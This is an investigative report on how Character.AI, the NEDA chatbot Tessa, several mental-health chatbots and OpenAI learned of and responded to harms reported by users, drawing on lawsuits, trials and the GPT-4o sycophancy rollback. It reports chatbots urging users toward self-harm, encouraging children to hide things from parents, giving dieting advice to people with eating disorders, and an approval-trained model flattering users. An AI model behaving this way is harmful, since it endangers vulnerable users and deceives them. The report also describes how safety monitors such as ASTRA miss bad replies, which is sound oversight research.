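As the lawsuit became public, the company said it was heartbroken by the loss of one of its users and published a list of safety measures. It had recently added a pop-up that directed people to a suicide-prevention line when they typed certain phrases about self-harm. It promised to make minors less likely to encounter sensitive or suggestive content, better detect conversations that broke its rules, revise the reminder that characters are not real people, and notify users after an hour of continuous chat.

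The pop-up shows that the company had started work before Garcia sued. In its announcement, the company described what it intended to do, but it did not disclose how many users had expressed suicidal thoughts or reported a harmful character, or give any results from testing the new measures. Parents could therefore learn very little about how serious the problem was.

In December 2024, two families in Texas filed a second lawsuit against Character.AI on behalf of their children. According to Michigan Public, they alleged that the chatbots' encouragement could turn dark, inappropriate or even violent. In one exchange quoted in the lawsuit, a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, and a chatbot responded by expressing sympathy for children who kill their parents. Days after the families sued, the company announced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers and plans for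 parental controls.

The first of those controls, introduced in March 2025, was a weekly email that told parents how long their child had used the app and which characters the child talked to most. It didn't include what was said in the chats, presumably to protect the teenager's privacy. Parents received it only if the teenager entered their email address, so a teenager who was hiding a relationship with a chatbot could choose not to. Kentucky's allegation that the app "lacks parental controls" is too strong if read literally, but this control would have done little for the children most at risk.

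### The March 2025 email

That same month, a user emailed Character.AI's help centre to report that a chatbot had become aggressive. The user wrote that the chatbot had told them "you are just a kid who have mental illness, good luck getting help" and had urged them to end their life. The exchange became public in October 2026, when Kentucky filed an unredacted version of its complaint and shared it with Jeff Horwitz of Reuters (2026).

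This email is the clearest public evidence of a user telling Character.AI directly about a serious harm. It came about five months after the company announced its first measures and three months after it announced its model for teenagers. If the user quoted the chatbot accurately, those measures had failed at least once, and anyone who read the email would have recognised the failure.

Horwitz does not report any reply to the email from the help centre or say how many similar messages it received. There is no public sign of whether anyone removed the character or looked at the conversation. A drug company's safety staff would have to be able to say how many similar reports they had received.

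Character Technologies probably could have found the conversation behind a user's report and worked out how often similar reports came in for each age group. In the January version of its complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company tracks its American users by platform and age group, including children under 13, and stores their conversations, declared ages and session data. The paragraph immediately after the claim about age groups is blacked out.

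Kentucky's other new examples also date from 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended a dangerous way to lose weight. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the people in these chats were children, but it does not give everyone's age. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Some may have been stress tests. The complaint's allegations about sexual conversation and drugs rely partly on an April 2025 assessment by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families.

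Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but has previously said that it prioritises its users' safety. Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both of its founders in August 2024, said that it had played no role in developing the company's products.

Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and could not. This is mildly encouraging, but it was one journalist's attempt on a platform with millions of characters, and harmful replies may appear only after long conversations. A proper test would use many characters and accounts of different ages, and compare the chatbots' behaviour before and after each change.

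### The court's ruling on missing reporting tools

In May 2025, a ruling in Garcia's case gave reporting channels some legal weight. The defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the lawsuit. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling could not establish what had happened to Garcia's son.

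The defendants argued that Character.AI is not a product. American product liability law covers defective goods, and courts have generally refused to apply it to ideas, such as bad advice in a book. Judge Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by the app maker Veisund. Her examples of alleged defects included the lack of age verification and reporting tools.

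On this reasoning, a family might have no product claim over a character's cruel remark but could have one over an app that gave a child no proper way to report it. A company that saved money by not building a reporting system would then be taking a legal risk. The help-centre email does not contradict the allegation. A determined user can complain by email, but a frightened child is more likely to find a reporting tool inside the chat, which can also send the character's identity and the preceding messages with the complaint.

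The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. She dismissed Alphabet and the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let the remaining claims go forward. Google stayed in the case, although it had argued that it neither made nor distributed the app.

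Discovery would have come next, and Garcia's lawyers could have demanded the company's records of user complaints and its internal discussions of them. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the reporting tools were missing or whether better ones would have made a difference.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for everyone under 18. The change took effect on 24 November, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. Until then, the company limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit in steps. It also said it would introduce age checks and apologised to its younger users for removing a feature they loved. These users had almost four weeks' notice, unlike Replika's users in 2023.

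The company cited news reports and regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in these chats. It added that open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content controls worked perfectly. This admission was significant because all its earlier measures had assumed that making the chats safer was enough. The company did not mention user complaints, although at least one had reached the help centre seven months earlier.

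Kentucky objects that the change left gaps. Minors could still use other features, including Stories, in which they set up scenes between characters. Kentucky alleges that some of these scenes involve explicit relationships and violence, and that children can get around the restriction by entering a false date of birth. The company says it has introduced age checks that go beyond asking for a birthday. Nobody has published a test showing how many children still get through, so it is hard to judge how much the change achieved.

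Even so, this was the strongest measure that either company took. It took the feature at the centre of the lawsuits away from minors, the group people were most worried about, and the company lost users and revenue as a result. It did not protect adults, who could still have the same kinds of conversation with the same characters.

### Settlements without findings

On 7 January 2026, the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI the next day. According to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), the company replied that it had been in contact with his office for months and was disappointed that he had gone to court. The Kentucky Lantern (2026) reported that the company also called safety its highest priority and pointed to the removal of open-ended chat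 for minors.

Garcia's settlement was one of many. Moen found that a court filing in a New York family's case describes a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, which a California probate court approved in July 2026. In October, Garcia and the plaintiffs in three other family lawsuits ended their cases "with prejudice", meaning they cannot bring the same claims again. The settlement terms are not in the court record.

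A settlement can be good for a family because it brings money sooner and spares them a trial about their child's death. But it is not an admission by the company, and the public learns little from it. By late October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen. After two years of litigation, courts had issued one ruling on what the law might allow, and there was no public account of what Character.AI knew about its users' complaints.

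### Bankruptcy and the sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer.

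The evidence is mixed on whether the lawsuits caused Character.AI's bankruptcy. Running a chatbot for millions of people, most of whom do not pay, is expensive even without lawsuits. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debts and attributed its failure to high development costs. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, an article on a small technology site, gives monthly losses of $8 million to $9 million.

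The bankruptcy raised the question of what would happen to Character.AI's safety promises under a new owner, which the company's announcements had never addressed. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a future owner could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Several states had been investigating the company since Garcia sued, and they said they had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

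The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) lists what the states say the chatbots did. They allege that characters posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualised and violent conduct, and encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents. No court has ruled on these allegations. But the warning about a new owner holds even if every one of them is false, because the company had adopted the restrictions by its own choice and few laws required them. (Some states have since passed laws on companion chatbots.)

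The attorneys general also worried that a buyer would acquire users' conversations with Character.AI's characters, in which people had discussed their mental health and relationships. Faisal reports that a coalition of 42 attorneys general later objected to the sale of users' chats, and that the company held more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

At the auction on 1 December 2026, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. A year earlier, it had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, saying the app had sometimes used them in sexually exploitative ways.

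Colin Adams, Character.AI's chief executive, said that safety had remained a priority throughout the sale and that the new owner was committed to the same standards. The buyer will receive adult users' accounts and chat histories, so that those users can continue without interruption, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. This should prevent the buyer from exploiting children's conversations, but it does not oblige the buyer to keep new children out of open-ended chat. A general commitment to high standards is also much weaker than a court order or a law.

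Neither sale is final. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, a second bidder, Immersive Holdings, can take its place.

People who complained to Character.AI may find it harder to get an answer if its planned sale goes through. The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms generally gets the product without the old owner's debts and legal liabilities. Someone a chatbot harmed in 2025 might then have a claim only against what is left of the bankrupt company, even though the same app is still running. The sale announcement also does not specify who will keep the help-centre emails, which may be the best surviving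 record of what users told the company and when.

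## What happened when mental-health chatbots gave harmful advice?

The best-documented case is Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a non-profit. In May 2023, Tessa gave weight-loss tips to people who asked it about eating disorders, and NEDA withdrew it within a day of receiving screenshots. Unlike Replika and Character.AI, Tessa began as a research project. Psychologists read its conversations and tested it in a randomised trial, but both involved an earlier version of the software.

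### The scripted version

The chatbot Tessa delivered a course called Body Positive to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and elsewhere wrote the conversations, and a company called X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software. Except in a few of the company's own modules, such as one for crises, Tessa could send only replies the researchers had written in advance.

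Even scripted replies could be harmful. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes six months of checking Tessa's conversations with 2,409 users. The main danger was automatic praise. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one recalled being underweight, and Tessa congratulated them on remembering a moment of confidence. Another user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy-eating goal, and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back. The researchers replaced this reply with one thanking users for thinking about the question, which removed the praise but still did not challenge the plan.

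Seven people did all this reading in a combined total of no more than 60 hours. Chan and colleagues recommended continuing the reading even after a chatbot was finished, because any later change could introduce new faults.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reported modest benefits from a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa or join a waiting list. After six months, Tessa's users worried slightly less about their weight and shape than the women on the waiting list, and had about twice the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder. Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. The trial is reasonable evidence for the scripted version of Tessa, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot that writes its own answers.

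### The upgrade and the early complaints

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa, which could then compose new answers. Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, called the change a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

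Monika Ostroff, who runs an eating disorders association in Massachusetts, reported dieting advice from Tessa in October 2022, seven months before the public complaint. Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones such as fruit. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says it came from Tessa's script, not from generative AI, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the research team, denies that her team wrote it.

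Rauws says NEDA reported another unsuitable answer in early 2023, this time from the generative feature, and that Cass dealt with it immediately. He would not describe the answer, citing the user's privacy. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, told Michigan Public she did not know which incident he meant.

Both times, the reporting worked in a narrow sense, because the complaint reached the vendor, which removed the text. But a complaint about one bad answer should also have led someone to ask how Tessa had produced it and what else it might say, and there is no public sign that anyone did.

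### The public complaint and NEDA's response

In March 2023, NEDA told its telephone helpline staff, who had just unionized, that it would close the service. On a recorded call obtained by KFF Health News and NPR, the chair of NEDA's board spoke of "a transition to Tessa". NEDA later said it had never intended the chatbot to replace the helpline. News of the closure led many people to try Tessa.

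Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) chatbot, how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her targets for losing weight and cutting calories. Maxwell described the exchange on Instagram on 29 May. Sarah Chase, NEDA's vice president for communications, called her post "a flat out lie" in a comment, according to The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023). Maxwell says that Chase asked for screenshots and then deleted her comments.

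Other people quickly got similar results. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and that her therapist had advised her not to lose weight. Tessa still recommended a diet and exercise. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the screenshots, NEDA took Tessa offline and thanked the people who had raised the problem.

NEDA then played down the failure. Thompson told VentureBeat (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023) that traffic had risen by 600% and "bad actors" had been trying to trick Tessa, but that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were "off messaging". That would be about 25 messages. But most of the 25,000 probably had nothing to do with losing weight, so the percentage doesn't measure how often Tessa gave dieting advice to people who asked for it. People with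 eating disorders also often want to lose weight, so their questions about it are unlikely to be tricks.

The number of people who had used Tessa is also unclear. Thompson told The Daily Dot that more than 2,500 people had used it before the complaints, and told VentureBeat that 5,289 had. The two figures may cover different periods.

Nobody has published evidence that Tessa's advice injured anyone. The people known to have received it were mostly professionals and campaigners who were testing the chatbot. NEDA or Cass would have had to search the conversations since the upgrade and contact the users to find out whether Tessa had given the same advice to people who were ill. Neither has said publicly that it did.

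### Who knew about the change

In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson said that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". She quoted Rauws as saying that Cass was still trying to work out how "a closed system" had given the weight-loss advice. The following week, The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reported that, according to Rauws, Cass had added an AI component in 2022 and its contract with NEDA allowed this. If Thompson quoted him accurately, Rauws either did not at first connect the advice with Cass's upgrade or did not mention the connection.

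NEDA says Cass never told it about the change and that it would have refused permission. Outsiders cannot judge whether Cass broke the contract without seeing it. The two accounts of early 2023 can both be true, because NEDA could have reported a bad answer without knowing generative AI had written it.

Rauws also defended the feature itself, saying that it drew only on authoritative sources, that its answers carried disclaimers and that Cass took less than an hour to fix any flaw users pointed out. But standard weight-loss advice that is sound for the general public can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, so good sources could not have prevented this failure. Cass needed to test the new feature on questions that people with eating disorders would ask, which Fitzsimmons-Craft's team could have supplied.

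Both organisations apologised. Thompson said that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content.

### What studies of newer chatbots record

A formal study could reveal harmful advice before a chatbot reaches the public, if the researchers look for it. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of mental-health chatbots. Only two had a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined what an adverse event was for a chatbot. Most had no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot. The review accepted only studies that reported some information about safety, so practice across the field may be worse, though commercial developers may have safeguards that they do not publish.

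The two studies with formal monitoring both found problems. One tested a generative version of Woebot, an established mental-health chatbot. Its developers put software filters before and after the language model, and tested the system with up to 42 invented users without finding a violation. The trial with real users still produced four undesired replies, including one that endorsed being hungover. The replies were fairly mild, and the developers recorded no serious harm.

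The other study was the trial of Therabot, in which clinicians supervised the chatbot's replies. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as ones giving medical advice. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe the inappropriate replies as adverse events. Yet *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of another chatbot, cites the same trial as having "noted no adverse events".

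A trial should count both chatbot failures and users who become ill, because either can happen without the other. The Therabot team's corrections also make its results harder to apply elsewhere, since a company with a million users could not have clinicians supervise every reply.

Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that chatbots with several layers of protection seemed to do better than those that relied mainly on written instructions to the model. That is plausible, but when a study reported no failures, the researchers may have missed them.

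### How one trial counted adverse events

Limbic, a British company, tested its therapy app, Limbic Care, on American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 540 people to the app or to a digital workbook with the same exercises. After excluding nine people who had been exposed to both, they compared 322 app users with 209 workbook users over six weeks.

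All participants were asked in a weekly survey whether they had experienced "any new adverse physical or mental health events". Anyone who said yes described what had happened. Clinical researchers read the descriptions each week and checked them against ISO 14155, an international standard for trials of medical devices. Under that standard, an event is, broadly, serious if it leads to death, a life-threatening illness, lasting impairment or a hospital stay. The researchers could then direct the participant to crisis support.

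McFadyen and colleagues found no difference in adverse events between app users and the comparison group. Many people have some health problem in any six-week period, so a count from the app users alone would have been hard to interpret. Participants did not have to decide whether the app was to blame, because comparing the groups was a better way to find out.

The trial could have missed harms, though. Someone whose chatbot has encouraged a delusion may not think anything adverse has happened. About 15% of the weekly surveys were missing, and a person in crisis is probably more likely than others to skip one. The researchers filled in missing answers statistically, which helps with averages but cannot show whether a particular person had an emergency. With 322 app users, the trial was also too small to rule out a rare but serious harm. Limbic's staff ran the trial themselves. They call it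 pre-registered, but the public registration is dated 10 June 2024, five days after they invited participants to start.

The app users spent much more time on the exercises than the workbook users, but their anxiety and depression did not improve more. Even a small added risk from the app would therefore have been hard to justify on the basis of symptoms.

### What happens after an alert

A weekly survey is too slow for someone who may be about to attempt suicide. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested a faster system for Sona, a generative AI chatbot for psychological well-being. This company study gives unusually detailed figures on what went wrong.

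In the second phase, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms used Sona for 30 days. A questionnaire answer could trigger an alert, and so could another AI model that read conversations after they ended. Alerts went to a team of clinicians, who tried to contact the person. There were 284 alerts about 172 people. The clinicians first tried to make contact after an average of 11.5 minutes, but reached only 73 of the 172 people (42%).

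One person triggered an alert at the start of the study, but the team could not reach them by phone, email or text. A month later, the same person triggered another alert, replied to text messages and described suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. A clinician asked the local crisis service to check on them, and it did so with the police.

In the first phase, clinicians phoned and then emailed the people who triggered alerts, but reached only 31% of them. The company then tried to improve its response by adding text messages and extending the clinicians' cover to 24 hours a day on weekdays. More than half of the people they never reached in the second phase kept talking to Sona after the alert, so an in-app message from a clinician might have worked better than a call from an unknown number.

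### An independent monitor

Sona's system looks mainly for danger in what the user writes. A monitor also needs to notice when the chatbot replies badly, as Tessa did. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes ASTRA, a tool built to do both. It is separate from the chatbot it checks, so developers do not have to rely on the chatbot's own filters.

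ASTRA uses OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, with instructions written by clinicians, to check a whole conversation for eight problems. Four concern the user: thoughts of self-harm, thoughts of harming others, flirting, and using the chatbot for something other than its purpose. The other four concern the chatbot: responding badly to thoughts of self-harm, responding badly to thoughts of harming others, flirting, and making rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks.

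To test ASTRA, three clinicians wrote 100 conversations between a user and an AI therapist. They made about half of the problems obvious and half subtle. Two people, at least one of them a clinician, rated each conversation, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers compared ASTRA's answers with these ratings using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

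ASTRA found every conversation in which the user had thoughts of self-harm and raised no false alarms (kappa 1). It was worse at judging the AI therapist, missing about a quarter of the cases in which the therapist responded badly to thoughts of self-harm (kappa 0.81) and about a third of those in which it made rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks (kappa 0.74). When ASTRA flagged either fault, it was nearly always right. Of the 100 conversations, 22 contained at least one error.

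The results are promising for a first test, but the test leaves out much of what users have reported. None of the eight categories specifically covers encouraging a delusion, fostering dependence or giving wrong medical advice. Tessa's diet tips would have had to count as "otherwise inappropriate remarks", in the category where ASTRA performed worst. Invented conversations are also likely to be tidier than real ones, and problems were far more common in this set than they would be in ordinary use. Szoke and colleagues say their results do not show that ASTRA is ready for use with real patients.

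### Did a medical purpose lead to better reporting?

In trials of mental-health chatbots, Limbic asked every participant about harm and included a comparison group, and the Woebot and Therabot teams recorded individual bad replies. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that such trials are exceptions even among mental-health chatbots. Replika and Character.AI have published nothing comparable about their users.

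Outside trials, Tessa's record looks much more like a companion chatbot's. Its operators learned of the failure from individual complaints, removed the offending text, and withdrew the chatbot only after a public post. Once NEDA had seen the evidence, it acted much faster than Luka or Character Technologies, but withdrawing Tessa was also easier because NEDA did not pay for the chatbot and had no subscribers to lose.

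Tessa's purpose gave everyone a standard for judging its replies. NEDA had a policy against promoting diets, and the researchers could compare the replies with what they had written. NEDA could therefore call Tessa's advice wrong without showing that it had made a user ill. A companion chatbot with no defined task is harder to judge this way, except when it does something plainly unacceptable.

A chatbot's label is a poor guide to how carefully the company monitors it. Glasner and colleagues describe Sona as a "benign wellness tool", yet its clinicians followed up alerts more systematically than most of the teams in the review, whose chatbots were built for mental health. Specialised chatbots do not necessarily handle crises better, either. Glasner and colleagues cite an evaluation of 29 chatbots, including mental-health apps, in which none met the criteria for an acceptable response to suicidal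 thoughts. The National Academy of Medicine panel thought that ChatGPT and Gemini were good at pointing people in distress to sources of help, and advised more caution with less popular chatbots.

The trials also tend to leave out the people most likely to be harmed. Limbic excluded anyone who said they were at risk of harming themselves, and five of the 21 studies in the review excluded people with suicidal thoughts. This is a sensible way to protect volunteers, but people at risk can use a chatbot once it is on sale, when there may be no weekly survey to track how they are doing.

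## What did OpenAI know, disclose and change after users reported crises?

When ChatGPT users began to report delusions in early 2025, OpenAI had nothing like Limbic's weekly survey and was not searching conversations for signs of distress. It heard about the problem from emails to its chief executive, and later from journalists and lawsuits. It withdrew one update within days because users found its flattery absurd. The changes meant to protect people in crisis took months, and OpenAI announced several of them only after a family had sued.

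### Warnings before ChatGPT

The fullest account of what happened inside OpenAI is the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Replika ran on OpenAI's language model. Steven Adler, the safety researcher who later read Allan Brooks's conversation, recalled distraught Replika users writing on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance. Some staff thought it was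 risky to let Replika use the model, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

Krueger told the newspaper that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". That fairly describes the general risk, though nobody seems to have predicted that a chatbot would persuade people they had made mathematical breakthroughs. The ban on adult content did not address the other problem Krueger had found, people's reliance on the model when they were vulnerable.

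OpenAI began studying its users' emotional attachment only in 2024, after people testing a more human-sounding voice mode told the chatbot "I'll miss you". With MIT, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. OpenAI therefore had evidence linking heavy use to poor mental health before the first wave of reports, although it could not tell which caused the other.

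### The emails of March 2025

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a burst of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than anyone else did. Some believed it was revealing deep truths about the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to several senior colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company had not seen before.

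These emails were spontaneous reports that reached people who could change the product and who noticed a pattern. But OpenAI had no ready way to find out how many other users were having similar conversations. Its investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and had not started searching for self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report what, if anything, OpenAI wrote back to the senders.

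### How an update taught ChatGPT to flatter

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the update had gone wrong.

OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write replies, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

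Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a hopeless business plan. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the existing signals and 3 on users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.5 to 5.4. If approval counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 5.5, and the model learns to flatter even though nobody at the company decided it should.

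OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so generally.

### Why staff doubts did not stop the release

OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update, and they A/B tested the best few by giving them to different groups of users and comparing the results. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

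OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway because the A/B test looked good.

The company and its employees differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true, since employees could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it in a formal review.

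OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. The safety checks that could block one dealt mostly with malicious users. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so the idea was not new or especially difficult.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because it measured approval and usage. The new training signal also rewarded approval, so a version that had learned to please people was bound to score well on the test. Apparently nobody checked whether users of the more sycophantic versions showed more signs of delusion or crisis than other users.

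### The rollback and what it left in place

Users complained at once. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In a more worrying complaint, a user wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that ChatGPT called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

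OpenAI responded quickly, probably in part because the fault was so easy to see. Anyone could post a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a terrible idea, but someone whose delusion had grown over three weeks of conversation was much less likely to recognise a fault.

OpenAI first published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer post, it admitted that releasing the update had been "the wrong call" and that it had not announced the changes properly. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. The developer Simon Willison had called the first post "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) compared the longer one with a good post-mortem of a service outage.

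Both posts were less candid about the version OpenAI had restored, which they described as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was GG, an update from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had written on X had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GG may well have been more balanced than HH, but somebody who read only the two official posts would have thought the sycophantic version was gone.

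The emails to Altman also arrived before HH existed, so withdrawing HH could not have removed whatever had prompted them.

### The cases that followed

*The New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Like the other collections of cases, this one cannot show how common such crises are. OpenAI has not published a comparable count of the crises that users and families reported to it.

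Some of the reports came from OpenAI's own employees. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, gave staff a presentation on protecting vulnerable users. Employees approached him afterwards, and some described difficult experiences their relatives or friends had had.

OpenAI's first clear public statement about delusions came on 4 August, about five months after the emails. The company wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and called these failures rare. The basis for "rare" is unclear, because Heidecke's team estimated how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania only after GPT-5 came out later that month.

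### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. He began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT occasionally suggested calling a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. In its final messages, it offered him instructions for ending his life.

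The parents of a teenage boy who died by suicide sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it took care. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the case also concerns OpenAI's choice to use its technology to block users who wanted copyrighted material, but not conversations about self-harm.

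On the same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It did not name Raine, but it referred to "recent heartbreaking cases". OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also said its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a message was, which let through replies they should have blocked.

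OpenAI wrote that it had learned about this weakness "over time" but gave no date. If the company already knew in March, it could have warned the people having the longest conversations or ended those conversations sooner.

In its answer to the court on 25 November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

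His history makes it harder to show that he would have lived without ChatGPT. The 100 referrals are a weaker defence, because they suggest that the software repeatedly detected the danger. OpenAI had also said that a chatbot can give a correct referral early in a conversation and a harmful answer later.

### What changed, and how long it took

The dates below suggest what prompted each change, but they cannot prove it. OpenAI says it was working on several of these measures before the Raines sued.

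| Change | What came before it | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback of the April update | Public complaints from 25 April 2025 | Three days |
| Reminders to take a break, August 2025 | Emails to Altman in March | About five months |
| GPT-5 as the default model, August 2025 | Emails to Altman in March | About five months |
| Parental controls, late September 2025 | Raine lawsuit, 26 August | About five weeks |
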